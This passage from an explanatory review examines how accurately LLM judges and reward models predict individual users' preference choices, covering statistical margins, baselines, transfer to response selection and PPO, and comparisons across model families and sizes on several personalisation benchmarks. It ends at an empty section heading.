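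| The consensus | It predicts some departures from the majority, or estimates general opinion better than a few annotators do |
| The same method with another person's past choices | This person's choices contain something useful that the other person's don't |

Always predicting each annotator's most frequent label can be hard to beat. On He and colleagues' harmlessness judgements, this baseline scores 50%, while non-personal LLM judges averaged 45% on a slightly larger set. On helpfulness, the judges scored 50% and the baseline 46%. When researchers drop ties and shuffle the responses, this baseline is no longer useful, because the label only records whether the preferred response was on the left or the right. A fair substitute would be a simple rule about the person, such as predicting that a given person always prefers the shorter response.

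The consensus is much harder to beat, since it matches more than three quarters of these annotators' labels. A predictor can score below it and still reflect something about the person's preferences, if it correctly predicts some of Omar's unusual choices but makes more mistakes elsewhere.

Deviation items, where the person departs from the consensus, help here, but accuracy on them is easy to misread. When there are two possible answers, random guessing gets half of them right, and always opposing the consensus gets them all right. He et al. therefore also measure how much more often the predictor departs from the consensus when the person does than when the person doesn't, a difference that is zero for random guessing.

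Beating a non-personal predictor doesn't prove that a model has learned the person's preferences. Twenty of Omar's past choices also show the model what the task looks like and what people tend to like, as would twenty of Mei's. The most informative comparison therefore gives the same model the same number of past choices from someone else.

He and colleagues made this comparison without running their models again. Most of the conversations had several annotators, so the researchers often already had a prediction based on Mei's examples for a pair that Omar had also judged. Scoring that prediction against Omar's answer shows how well Mei's examples predict Omar's preferences. The researchers had distributed the conversations at random, so Mei's examples differed from Omar's in subject only by chance.

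Arena is different because users choose their own subjects. If Omar asks about cooking and Mei asks about tax law, replacing Omar's history with Mei's removes the cooking examples as well as the evidence of Omar's taste. Romanova and colleagues tested how much this matters in their news task. Nearly all the users in these results were also in the training data.

| History given to the model | Accuracy |
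|---|---|
| The user's own articles | 79.4% |
| Other users' articles, matched by category and similar in wording | 78.4% |
| None, in either training or testing | 77.1% |
| A similar user's articles | 75.8% |
| None in testing, after training with histories | 74.5% |
| A random user's articles | 69.2% |

Using the user's own history scores 10.1 points higher than using a random user's, but most of that gap may come from the wrong history making predictions worse rather than from personalisation. A random history scores 7.9 points below a model trained and tested without histories, and the user's own history scores 2.3 points above that model. The user's own history also scores 0.9 points above closely matched articles by other people. Removing the history only at test time lowers the score by 4.8 points, which overstates the history's benefit because that model was never trained to predict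 without one.

These numbers may not hold for preference pairs, since a user's usual subjects are an especially strong clue to an article's category. The result is still a good reason to take the substitute history from someone with similar interests. *Less Is Personal* (2026) does something similar, comparing a content-matched replacement with random replacements and with swaps of the whole profile.

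### How large a difference counts

A test uses a limited sample of choices, so another sample would give a somewhat different accuracy. For an accuracy p measured on n independent pairs, Miller gives the standard error as

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

and the 95% margin as 1.96 times that. An accuracy of 60% on 580 pairs has a margin of 4.0 points. On 10,000 pairs the margin is 1.0 point. Halving the margin takes four times as many pairs.

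Ryan and colleagues report margins of error of about 4 points for LLM judges on the Arena part, but 5 to 6 points for most reward models. The judges' margins are probably smaller because they were calculated from twice as many answers. The reward models' percentages are consistent with a test set of 284 pairs, and the judges' percentages with 568. The researchers probably showed the judges each pair in both orders and counted the two answers separately. Two answers about the same pair aren't independent, so the judges' real margin is probably wider than 4 points.

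Choices by one person aren't independent either. If a predictor misjudges Omar's taste, it will probably get many of his choices wrong. When each person contributes m choices and the correlation between results for the same person is ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). Suppose the 580 pairs come from 20 people with 29 pairs each, and ρ is 0.1. The factor is then 1.95, which widens the margin from 4.0 to 7.8 points. On DROP, a reading test that asks several questions about each passage, Miller found that allowing for the grouping tripled the standard error.

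One remedy is to draw people at random from the test set, allowing repeats and keeping all of each person's pairs, and then recalculate the accuracy. Doing this thousands of times shows how much the accuracy varies. Ryan and colleagues appear to treat pairs as independent, since their margins of error are close to those from the simple formula. Their margins of about 1.2 points for judges on PRISM are probably too narrow, because many of those pairs come from the same conversation.

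Comparing two predictors on the same pairs has the opposite effect. Here is a made-up result for predictors X and Y on 580 pairs.

| | Y right | Y wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **X right** | 300 | 65 |
| **X wrong** | 35 | 180 |

X scores 62.9% and Y 57.8%, a difference of 5.2 points. Both were tested on the same pairs, and the 480 pairs on which both were right or both were wrong don't favour either predictor. A paired test accounts for this and gives a margin of error of 3.4 points on the difference, so X is probably better. If they had been tested on separate samples of this size, the margin would be 5.6 points, and X's lead could be chance. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that a paired comparison which also averages repeated answers can detect differences several times smaller.

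This example again treats the pairs as independent. He et al. avoid that assumption by calculating each predictor's accuracy separately for each annotator and testing whether the differences between predictors are consistent across the 21 annotators. They also correct for testing 64 combinations of model, type of evidence and number of examples. Without a correction, about three of the 64 would pass the usual 5% threshold even if none had an effect.

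These margins don't account for randomness in training. When Romanova and colleagues repeated a training run with the same settings and random seed, accuracy fell from 74.5% to 73.5%. A newly trained model's one-point lead may therefore disappear if someone retrains it.

### Does higher accuracy lead to better responses?

*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) notes that high accuracy on test pairs doesn't guarantee good results when a reward model is used to select responses or train a language model. If the reward model badly overrates one kind of response, best-of-N selection will keep choosing it, even if that kind is too rare in the test pairs to affect accuracy much.

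Ma and colleagues compared six reward models on Personalized RewardBench. Each reward model picked one of 16 responses written by a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. Ma and colleagues also used each reward model to train the small model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method. A larger Qwen model then graded the responses from 0 to 1 on how well they covered the user's rubric. The figures below are averages over three subject areas. Without selection or training, the small model scored 0.136.

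| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy | Best-of-16 grade (rank) | Grade after PPO (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 70.9% | 0.226 (1) | 0.333 (1) |
| Skywork-V2-8B | 68.5% | 0.187 (5) | 0.142 (4) |
| Skywork-V2-1B | 66.9% | 0.190 (3) | 0.165 (3) |
| Skywork-V2-3B | 66.8% | 0.190 (4) | 0.093 (5) |
| InternLM2-20B | 65.9% | 0.179 (6) | 0.077 (6) |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 (2) | 0.329 (2) |

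The most accurate model is also the most useful, but the least accurate one is the second most useful. On Personalized RewardBench, the rank correlation between accuracy and usefulness is 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings, and 0 would mean no relationship. For the two parts of PersonalRewardBench, the PPO correlations are 0.03 and 0.14. With six models, a correlation must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. Leaving out InternLM2-1.8B would raise the two Personalized RewardBench correlations to 0.70 and 0.90, so the result depends heavily on one model.

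Ma and colleagues put more weight on NDCG, a measure that depends mainly on getting the top of the ranking right. Their benchmark scores 0.92 for best-of-16, compared with 0.66 and 0.70 for the parts of PersonalRewardBench. But a random ordering of six models averages 0.70. Any ordering that puts InternLM2-7B first scores at least 0.90, and a random ordering puts it first one time in six.

They also argue that the rankings are robust because they measured each model's accuracy to within about 3 points in each subject area. That precision doesn't show whether the relationship would hold for other reward models, since they compared only six. Three of the six are also within about a point of each other in accuracy, so their order could easily change.

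Ma and colleagues also ran PPO without the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, and in 7 of the 18 combinations of reward model and subject area, the trained model scored below the untrained one. Some of the PPO ranking may therefore reflect which training runs went wrong. In the benchmark's standard setup, the reward models also get no information about the user, so the comparison provides no evidence on whether the accuracy gained from information about a person leads to responses that person prefers.

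Other tests of usefulness do involve personalised models. In *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026), a personalised ranking model chose among 64 candidate responses. On all nine datasets, its choices overlapped more with the reference texts than the choices of four general reward models did. Its lead over the best of the four was 0.010 to 0.048 on a scale from 0 to 1. *P-GenRM* (2026) trained response models with a personalised reward model and had three LLM judges rate how well the resulting responses suited each user. In neither test did the users themselves judge the responses.

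*PRISM-X* (2026) brought back 530 participants two years after the original PRISM study and had them talk to four models without knowing which was which. One model had been trained on individual participants' earlier ratings. Participants rated and ranked the models and bid money for them, which tests usefulness without relying on an LLM judge or a reference text.

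## How accurate are models from different families?

The newest direct comparison, from November 2026, found almost no difference in accuracy between models from three companies. In *DSArena*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked users to upload a data set with a question about it, then choose between complete analyses by two unnamed models. They also gave 500 of these pairs to three LLM judges, without any information about the user.

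| Judge | Company | Matched the user's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | 336 of 500 (67.2%) |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | Xiaomi | 333 of 500 (66.6%) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 331 of 500 (66.2%) |

Each percentage has a margin of error of about 4 points, so a lead of five pairs is very little evidence that one model is more accurate than another. These seem to be the most recent models with published scores of this kind. The strongest models of late 2026 don't appear to have any.

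All three judges differed from the users in similar ways. When one report had more figures, users chose it 69.7% of the time and the judges 56.7% on average. A rule that always picked the report with more figures would therefore have done about as well as any judge, although it can't be used when both reports have the same number. In 37 pairs, the judges agreed that one report was more correct and the other had better figures. The judges picked the more correct report in 68% to 78% of these pairs, and users picked it in 41%. A judge that got better at spotting statistical mistakes might get worse at predicting these users' choices.

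The judges had to pick the better analysis, not predict the user's vote. Asking for a prediction might have raised their scores, since a model may have learned that people like charts. The 500 pairs also differ from the rest of the data in some way. Users chose the report with more pages 69% of the time in this sample but only 50% of the time across all 2,038 votes, a gap that random sampling can't easily explain.

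Accuracy also only weakly predicts which of two ordinary chatbot replies a user will prefer. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that an Arena user with average tastes picks the more accurate of two otherwise identical responses 57% of the time when their accuracy scores are 10 and 7. About 16% of users give accuracy no weight.

### A wider comparison on emotional conversations

In May 2026, Lubrano and colleagues found large differences in accuracy among the eleven models they tested on AttuneBench. Participants compared three versions of each chatbot reply, including one they had drafted themselves. The models had to predict the participant's preferences from the conversation alone.

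| Model | Company | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 64.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 63.7% |
| MiMo v2 Pro | Xiaomi | 59.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | 56.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 53.8% |
| Mistral Large | Mistral AI | 51.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 47.0% |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 46.1% |
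| Qwen 2.5 72B | Alibaba | 45.0% |

The company that made a model is a weak predictor of its score. Anthropic's four models range from 51.2% to 64.6%, which is about two thirds of the gap between the lowest and highest scores in the table.

The difference in accuracy was statistically significant for 47 of the 55 pairs of models. That test treats all 200 conversations as independent, but three of the eleven participants supplied 128 of them. Ranking the models separately for each participant avoids this problem. One or the other of the two Opus models came first for seven of the eleven participants. This would happen only about once in a thousand times if all the models were equally accurate, so the Opus lead is unlikely to be chance. Accuracy still varied widely between participants, with Opus 4.7 scoring 54% for one and 78% for another.

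It is less clear what the lead measures. The participant's own draft appears in two of the three pairs at each turn, and people presumably often preferred what they had written. If they always did, a model that recognised the draft, always picked it and guessed on the third pair would score 83% on average, while one that always rejected it would score 17%. A slight tendency to favour or reject human writing could therefore produce most of the spread in the table. It could also explain why some models scored below 50%, which a model that was only guessing wouldn't do consistently. Such a tendency wouldn't help much in predicting choices between two chatbot replies.

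Favouritism towards a company's own models doesn't seem to explain the result. The Opus models scored about 65% when the original reply came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 76% when it came from OpenAI's GPT-4o, though each figure is based on fewer than ten conversations. The task is also hard for people. Three annotators predicting the participants' preferences in seven of the conversations scored 50%, 63% and 72%, while the eleven models averaged 54% on the same seven.

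### The 2025 results on PersonalRewardBench

In June 2025, Ryan and colleagues published scores for seven models from the Qwen, GPT and Gemini families on both parts of PersonalRewardBench. None of the models had any information about the person whose preferences they were predicting.

| Model | Arena pairs | PRISM pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.9% | 56.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 60.7% | 56.3% |
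| Qwen3-8B | 61.4% | 55.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.2% | 56.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63.2% | 57.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.3% | 56.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.1% | 56.5% |

The models' scores span 8.3 points on Arena and 1.8 on PRISM, partly because Arena has fewer pairs. If seven equally good models were each tested on a separate sample, chance alone would typically spread their scores over 5 to 8 points with Arena's number of pairs and about 2 points with PRISM's. Here all the models judged the same pairs, which reduces the spread due to chance, so some of the Arena differences are probably real. The PRISM differences are small enough that they may all be noise.

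The Qwen scores on Arena have margins of 1.0 to 1.5 points, which aren't comparable with the margins of about 4 points for the Llama models in the same study. Ryan and colleagues ran each Qwen model five times, so its margin reflects how much the score changes when the same model judges the same pairs again. It doesn't include the uncertainty from testing only 89 users. The GPT and Gemini scores come from single runs.

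The two datasets also require different kinds of judgement. A more capable model is more likely to identify which of two answers works, which helps with the software questions common on Arena. This ability helps less on PRISM, where many pairs consist of two short replies from the same model.

PRISM choices can be predicted with more than 57% accuracy, since a non-personal reward model that Ryan and colleagues trained on other PRISM ratings reached 64%. PRISM participants therefore share some preferences that all seven prompted models missed, perhaps because the models judge replies by similar criteria.

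Gemini 2.5 may also score high on Arena because it was tuned on the public Arena votes. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4.9 points higher than Gemini 2.0 Flash on Arena and 0.5 points lower on PRISM. Tuning on Arena votes could produce that pattern, but so could greater knowledge of software.

GPT-4o-mini may compare better with Gemini 2.5 than its 59.9% accuracy suggests, because it was one of the five judges used to filter the pairs and Gemini 2.5 wasn't.

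### Three families on Personalized RewardBench

Ma and colleagues compared newer models in April 2026 and found a clearer order. The last column averages the three subject areas.

| Model | Arts | Lifestyle | Society | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.4% | 75.9% | 75.5% | 74.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.3% | 70.7% | 73.6% | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 70.9% | 66.8% | 67.7% |

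Each score for a single area has a margin of error of about 3 points, and each average has a margin of about 1.7. Gemini's average lead over Claude is 4.1 points, give or take 2.4. Claude's average lead over GPT is 2.8 points, which is just outside the margin of error and comes almost entirely from questions about society. Every question in this benchmark comes from a different user, so repeated choices by the same person don't distort these margins.

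Gemini 3 Flash also wrote both responses in every pair, so some of its lead could come from familiarity with its own writing. Its predictions may rely on the same assumptions as the responses it wrote to satisfy the user, or it may detect slight awkwardness in the ones it wrote to avoid certain points. Ma and colleagues don't report a version of the benchmark with responses from another company's model, which would test this.

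None of the models saw the user's profile or rubric, so their scores reflect the overlap between personal rubrics and what most people want. In one example, a user asks about a problem at work, and their rubric includes communication with their supervisor. The chosen answer suggests a structured conversation with the supervisor, while the rejected one turns to technical details. A model can prefer the chosen answer without knowing anything about the user. Knowing what most people want would not help the model if the user's rubric called for something unusual.

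Gemini 3 Flash's 75.9% accuracy on lifestyle questions isn't comparable with Gemini 2.5 Pro's 68.1% on Arena, where the correct answer was the response a person actually chose.

### What happened when models got a profile

Ma and colleagues then gave reward models a profile containing the ten earlier questions from the user that a search model rated most relevant to the current one, each with the explanation the user had written alongside it. Adding this profile directly to the prompt lowered accuracy.

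They suggest that standard reward models can't use the profile because these models were trained only on prompts and responses. The profile also gives only indirect evidence of what a user prefers. If Omar once asked how to repair a bicycle, we learn that he is interested in bicycles, but not whether he prefers short answers. The model has to work out what an earlier question implies about the current one, and it can easily mistake the old question for part of the new request.

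Accuracy returned to about its original level, and often exceeded it, when Ma and colleagues replaced the raw profile with a rubric written by another model. They trained this "planner" on separate questions from LaMP-QA to read a profile and write a likely rubric for the new question. But the planner learned from examples that included the correct rubrics, and the benchmark uses rubrics of the same kind to define the right answer. A service that has only its users' old messages couldn't train a planner this way.

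Ma and colleagues also trained five kinds of reward model on Arena votes, with and without a short description of the user. The description raised accuracy in 12 of 15 combinations of method and subject area when the base was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but in only 5 when the base had 3 billion parameters. The largest gain was from 49.3% to 56.7%, still well below the 71.2% that another model scored without a description.

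The "without profile" label on these results is slightly misleading because two of the five methods still received some profile information in that version. For those two, the comparison tested the effect of adding a summary to that information, so a small or negative effect doesn't show that information about the user is useless.

In AttuneBench, Lubrano and colleagues also tested the models with the participant's psychological profile and their mood before the conversation. Opus 4.7 scored 69.5% with this information and 64.6% without it, but the higher figure covers only 25 conversations and the lower one covers all 200, so the 25 may have been easier. Across all eleven models, the average was 54.6% with the profile and 53.6% without. A personality questionnaire may not help much in predicting which of three replies someone will like.

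### When the test format changes the score

DeepSeek's models show how much a score can depend on how the test is run. *SenseJudge* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected judgements from three annotators on 1,000 pairs of responses to requests from real chatbot users. It presented each pair to the models in both orders, without describing the annotators' preferences. The models are older than those in the other 2026 comparisons.

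| Model | Company | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Alibaba | 66.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 66.6% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 64.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Alibaba | 63.9% |
| Qwen-Plus | Alibaba | 60.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta | 60.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 53.0% |

With 1,000 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the top four are hard to separate. The gap of nearly 14 points between the two DeepSeek models is far too large to be chance, but DeepSeek-R1 isn't necessarily a poor judge. Li and colleagues counted an answer as wrong unless it contained an exact phrase naming the preferred response, so a model as accurate as DeepSeek-V3 would score 53% if it left out this phrase one time in five.

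Accuracy also varied with the kind of request. DeepSeek-V3 matched the annotators on 77% of general questions but only 62% of translation requests and 63% of creative writing requests. A family's overall score therefore depends partly on the mix of requests in the test.

Response order can have a large effect on a model's choices. In *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked four responses on behalf of a described persona, then ranked them again after they were shown in reverse order. It picked a different winner in 42 of 96 cases. Choices between two responses are probably more stable, since there are fewer close competitors, but order effects still limit accuracy. If reversing the order changes a model's pick on 20% of pairs, one of its two answers on each of those pairs must be wrong, so its average accuracy over both orders can't exceed 90%.

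### Which differences hold up

Sampling error probably doesn't explain three of the leads between families: Opus over the non-Anthropic models on AttuneBench, Gemini 3 Flash over Claude and GPT on Personalized RewardBench, and Gemini 2.5 Pro over GPT-4o-mini on Arena. The Arena lead is the least certain because, at 8.3 points, it barely exceeds the widest reasonable margin of error, which is about 8 points if Ryan and colleagues had 284 independent pairs. Testing both models on the same pairs should narrow that margin, but having several pairs from each user would widen it.

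Gemini's lead comes closest to repeating across tests. A Gemini model also did best in *AISE-Bench* (2026), which compared judges with human assessments of answers to academic questions. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.77 on a pairwise measure where guessing gives 0.5, ahead of DeepSeek-V3.2 at 0.73 and Qwen3-235B at 0.72. With 173 pairs, those gaps could easily be due to chance, and the test measured general quality rather than personal preference. Gemini had no lead on PRISM, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better than guessing on AttuneBench. There are also specific reasons to doubt Gemini's two large leads, because it may have been tuned on Arena votes in one case and was used to write the responses in the other.

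Claude's advantage over GPT depends on which models are compared. On AttuneBench, Opus had a large lead over the GPT models, but Sonnet 4.6 scored between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. The other two comparisons didn't include Opus. Sonnet 4.6 scored higher than GPT-5.1 on Personalized RewardBench, and by November, Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna were only a point apart on data analyses.

There is less evidence on other families. Grok appears only on AttuneBench, and none of these comparisons includes the Chinese Kimi models. Qwen has been in several, but its results have been inconsistent. Qwen 2.5 72B matched GPT-4o in Li and colleagues' test but came last on AttuneBench, where its score was 19 points lower.

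## Do more capable models predict individual choices better?

If predicting choices depended mainly on general ability, the models that do best on hard tests of programming and science would also predict people's choices best. A rank correlation measures how closely two such orderings match, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. For n models, with d the difference between a model's two ranks, Spearman's formula is

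ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Two widely used indexes measure models' general ability. The Decoder reports that version 4.0 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index gives equal weight to agent tasks, programming, scientific reasoning and general questions. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. No 2026 study seems to have correlated either index with accuracy at predicting individual choices, but published scores allow a rough estimate of the correlation for AttuneBench. The index scores below come from MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), a copy of the Artificial Analysis ranking.

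| Model | Index (rank) | AttuneBench accuracy (rank) | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.2 (1) | 53.8% (2) | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57.3 (2) | 64.6% (1) | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.2 (3) | 50.3% (3) | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 56.8 (4) | 47.0% (4) | 0 |

This gives ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8, but chance alone would produce a correlation at least this high one time in six, since four of the 24 possible orderings of four models give 0.8 or more. Three of the index scores are also within half a point of each other. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro the same score, although their accuracy on AttuneBench differs by 14 points. GPT-5.5 also gets that score when it runs at medium effort.

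Adding Claude Haiku 4.5 to the comparison lowers ρ to 0.2. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Haiku a score of 140 on the Epoch index, while *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 155. Haiku is therefore the least capable of the five models, but it has the second-highest accuracy. Qwen 2.5 72B is almost certainly weaker than all five, since Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* gives a smaller coding model from the same generation a score of 120. Qwen also has the lowest accuracy, so adding it raises ρ to 0.54. The 95% interval for six models runs from roughly −0.5 to 0.9, so these scores are compatible with a strong positive relationship, no relationship or a moderately negative one.

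Other results from AttuneBench also give little sign of a single general ability. Opus 4.7 ranked first of eleven models at predicting which reply participants preferred, but last at predicting which behaviours they wanted from a reply, such as asking a follow-up question. Across the eleven models, the correlation between scores on the two tasks was −0.36, though with so few models that could be chance. Having the models record their reasoning didn't help. Their average accuracy was 53.1% on the 50 conversations tested this way, compared with 53.6% on all 200 without recorded reasoning.

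### Comparing sizes within a family

Models from one family share much of their design and training, so comparing them isolates the effect of size better than comparing models from different companies. Ryan and colleagues tested three sizes of Llama on PersonalRewardBench without giving them any information about the user. They also trained each size as an ordinary reward model on other people's choices and the test users' earlier choices.

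| Llama model | Arena, prompted | Arena, trained | PRISM, prompted | PRISM, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 54.2% | 69.0% | 51.7% | 61.7% |
| 8B | 53.7% | 68.3% | 52.8% | 64.3% |
| 70B | 56.7% | 71.5% | 54.4% | 63.5% |

The 70B model has more than 20 times as many parameters as the 3B model, but it is only about 2.5 points more accurate on each dataset. The difference on PRISM is probably real, while the difference on Arena is well within the margin of error. The models also come from different Llama releases, so size may not explain all of the improvement.

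Training on choices made a much larger difference than model size. The trained 3B model beat the prompted 70B model by 12 points on Arena and 7 on PRISM. The prompted models therefore seem to do worse mainly because they lack information about what these users tend to like, and making a model larger does little to fix that.

More capable models in other families also show little or no gain in accuracy. Qwen3-32B is 0.8 points more accurate than Qwen3-8B on Arena and 1.1 points more accurate on PRISM. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores about 6 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash on the Epoch index, but is only 0.9 points more accurate on Arena and is 0.2 points less accurate on PRISM.

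Model families still rank in broadly the same order on both datasets. Across the three prompted Llama models and the seven Qwen, GPT and Gemini models, the two rankings have a correlation of 0.88, which is too high to attribute to chance. The Gemini models come first on both datasets and the Llama models come last. General ability could explain this, but the filter used two Llama models as judges, which probably lowered Llama's scores. This may be why the 70B model scored below Qwen3-8B.

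Ma and colleagues tested five families of reward models on Personalized RewardBench, again without user information. These are averages over the three subject areas.

| Family | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 | 54.4% (1.8B) | 70.9% (7B) | 65.9% (20B) |
| Skywork-V2 | 66.9% (1B) | 66.8% (3B) | 68.5% (8B) |
| R3 | 65.9% (4B) | 68.1% (8B) | 69.6% (14B) |
| mR3 | 65.7% (4B) | 66.0% (8B) | 63.8% (14B) |
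| RM-R1 | 67.4% (7B) | – | 67.8% (14B) |

The largest model beats the smallest in four of the five families, but the gap exceeds the margin of error of about 2.4 points only in InternLM2 and R3. Ma and colleagues' conclusion that performance is largely decoupled from size is therefore a little strong. The most informative comparison is between R3 and its multilingual version, mR3. Both start from Qwen3 models of the same three sizes, yet accuracy rises with size in R3 and falls in mR3. A reward model's training seems to matter at least as much as its size.

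Whether the larger Skywork model does better also depends on the subject. The 8B model leads the 1B model by about 4 points on arts and on society, but trails it by about 4 points on lifestyle. Each score has a margin of about 3 points, so some of this may be noise. Ma and colleagues found a gap too large to be noise when they trained ordinary reward models on Arena votes: Llama 3B averaged 70.4% and Llama 8B only 59.2%. Size is unlikely to explain a gap that large, and it is more likely that the training settings suited one model better than the other.

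### Correctness and taste

A more capable model is better at noticing that an answer is wrong, but how much this helps depends on how often people choose the correct answer. Let q be the share of people who choose the more correct response, and c the share of pairs on which the judge picks it. If the judge's mistakes are unrelated to people's choices, its accuracy is

q × c + (1 − q) × (1 − c)

Suppose models predict that people will choose the response the model judges more correct, and a stronger model raises c, the share of pairs judged correctly, from 70% to 95%. If 90% of people choose the more correct response, prediction accuracy rises from 66% to 86%. If 57% do, the estimate for average Arena users when two responses differ moderately in correctness, prediction accuracy rises from 53% to 56%. If 41% do, as in the data analyses where one report was more correct and the other had better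 figures, prediction accuracy falls from 46% to 42%.

*Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt) provides good evidence that ability helps a model judge two answers when only one is correct. Five models judged pairs of answers to questions with known solutions, and models that were good at a task were also good at judging answers to it. In 60% of pairs, both answers were right or both were wrong, and the judges relied on superficial cues. On those pairs, making an answer repetitive cut the judges' preference for it from 81% to 29%. Repetition had no such effect when only one answer was correct.

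People's own choices are less tied to correctness. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that 22% of Arena users prefer a response of low accuracy to an otherwise similar one of middling accuracy, and that 32% prefer middling to high. In Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, a study of over 50,000 votes from people in the UK and US, reasoning models got top marks for helpfulness and completeness but finished in the bottom half on preference. On the French site Compar:IA, Gemini 2.5 Flash ranks above the much more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro, with or without an adjustment for formatting. These results are about the models that write the answers, but they also mean that a judge model will often be wrong if it predicts that people will choose the more capable model's answer.

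Correctness doesn't explain all of the differences between models, though. If it did, a larger Llama should gain more on Arena than on PRISM, because Arena has far more software questions, but the gains are about the same. AttuneBench also has some of the largest differences between models, even though emotional conversations seldom have a correct reply.

### Filtered pairs and the models' own standards

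PersonalRewardBench may understate the advantage of larger models because its filter removed pairs on which all five judges agreed. Many of these pairs were probably easy for a 70B model but difficult for a 3B one, so removing them would shrink the gap between the two. Testing both models on the 2,589 Arena pairs that this filter removed would show by how much.

But the filter can't be the whole explanation. The trained Llama models still predict choices on the remaining pairs fairly well, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better than guessing on AttuneBench, which didn't use this filter.

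Another possibility is that stronger models apply firmer standards for a good response and predict that people will apply the same ones. *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification and Judging* (2026) mainly measured agreement with another model's verdicts rather than with people's choices. Agreement with GPT-6.1 Sol rose from 0.18 to 0.45 between the 9B and 27B versions of one model, and from 0.14 to 0.43 in another family. The tasks differ too much to compare these large gains directly with Llama's small ones, but the contrast fits the idea that larger models come to agree with each other more than with people.

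AttuneBench gives mixed support. Five of its eleven models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, tended to rank replies higher when the participant ranked them lower, so they may have applied a standard that the participants didn't share. But Qwen 2.5 72B, a much less capable model, did the same, so the problem isn't limited to strong models. Ten of the eleven also favoured their own drafts over the participant's version. The exception, Opus 4.6, came second on accuracy, but Opus 4.7 favoured its own drafts and came first.

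### Could training data explain Gemini's lead?

Ryan and colleagues suggest that Google tuned Gemini 2.5 on public Arena votes. If Google trained on the same votes that are in the test, the model may have memorised some answers, and its score is weak evidence of how well it predicts new choices. If Google trained on other Arena votes, the model may have learned what Arena users generally like. That is a real ability to predict their choices, but it comes from relevant training data, so it isn't evidence that general capability helps.

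The trained Llama models make the second version plausible, because a weak model can reach Gemini 2.5 Pro's score with the right data. After training on Arena votes, the 3B Llama model scored 69.0%, about the same as Gemini's 68.1%.

On the other hand, PRISM has been public since 2024, so a company collecting preference data could have used it too. Yet Gemini 2.5 Pro improved on Gemini 2.0 Flash only on Arena. That improvement is also small, about 14 of the 284 pairs that the test set seems to contain.

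Researchers could test three explanations for Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead over Gemini 2.0 Flash by comparing the models on different sets of votes. If 2.5 Pro had memorised test votes, its lead should disappear on votes cast after its release. If it had learned Arena users' tastes, the lead should persist on new votes, including those about films or travel. If it simply knew more about software, the lead should be mostly on software questions.

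### Making use of past choices

More capable models might be better at learning from evidence about a person, even if they are no better at guessing what that person likes without it. Ryan and colleagues gave each Llama model a selection of the person's past choices. The table shows how many points this added or removed.

| Llama model | Change on Arena | Change on PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| 3B | −1.1 | 0.0 |
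| 8B | +1.4 | +2.1 |
| 70B | +5.3 | +3.4 |

Larger models gain more from personal information on both datasets. The effect of model size is less clear without that information. The PRISM results are stronger evidence because the Arena scores have margins of error of about 4 points.

Part of the 70B model's gain might come from the filter. The benchmark contains disproportionately many pairs that this model originally got wrong, and any change to the prompt could correct some of those mistakes by chance. But adding demographic details or a written description of the person also changed the prompt, and the model's PRISM accuracy stayed at about 54%, so the past choices themselves probably helped.

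Larger models also seem better at working out what a person wants. Ryan and colleagues had each Llama model describe PRISM participants from their past choices, then used GPT-4o-mini to check whether each description matched what the participant had said they wanted from a chatbot. 50% of the 8B model's descriptions matched, as did 56% of the 70B model's. When the descriptions were compared with what a randomly chosen participant had said, 46% to 47% matched. When one model wrote the description and another made the prediction, accuracy depended mostly on the model making the prediction.

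The pattern is less consistent among stronger models. With a description and selected past choices, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on Arena fell from 68.1% to 66.4%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell by half a point. These drops are only about five pairs and one or two pairs, respectively, so they may be due to chance. A model that could already predict what Arena users like would also have less to gain. On PRISM, both models improved by more than a point, but GPT-4o-mini improved by 2.8 points, the most of the seven models outside the Llama family.

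### What a fair test would need

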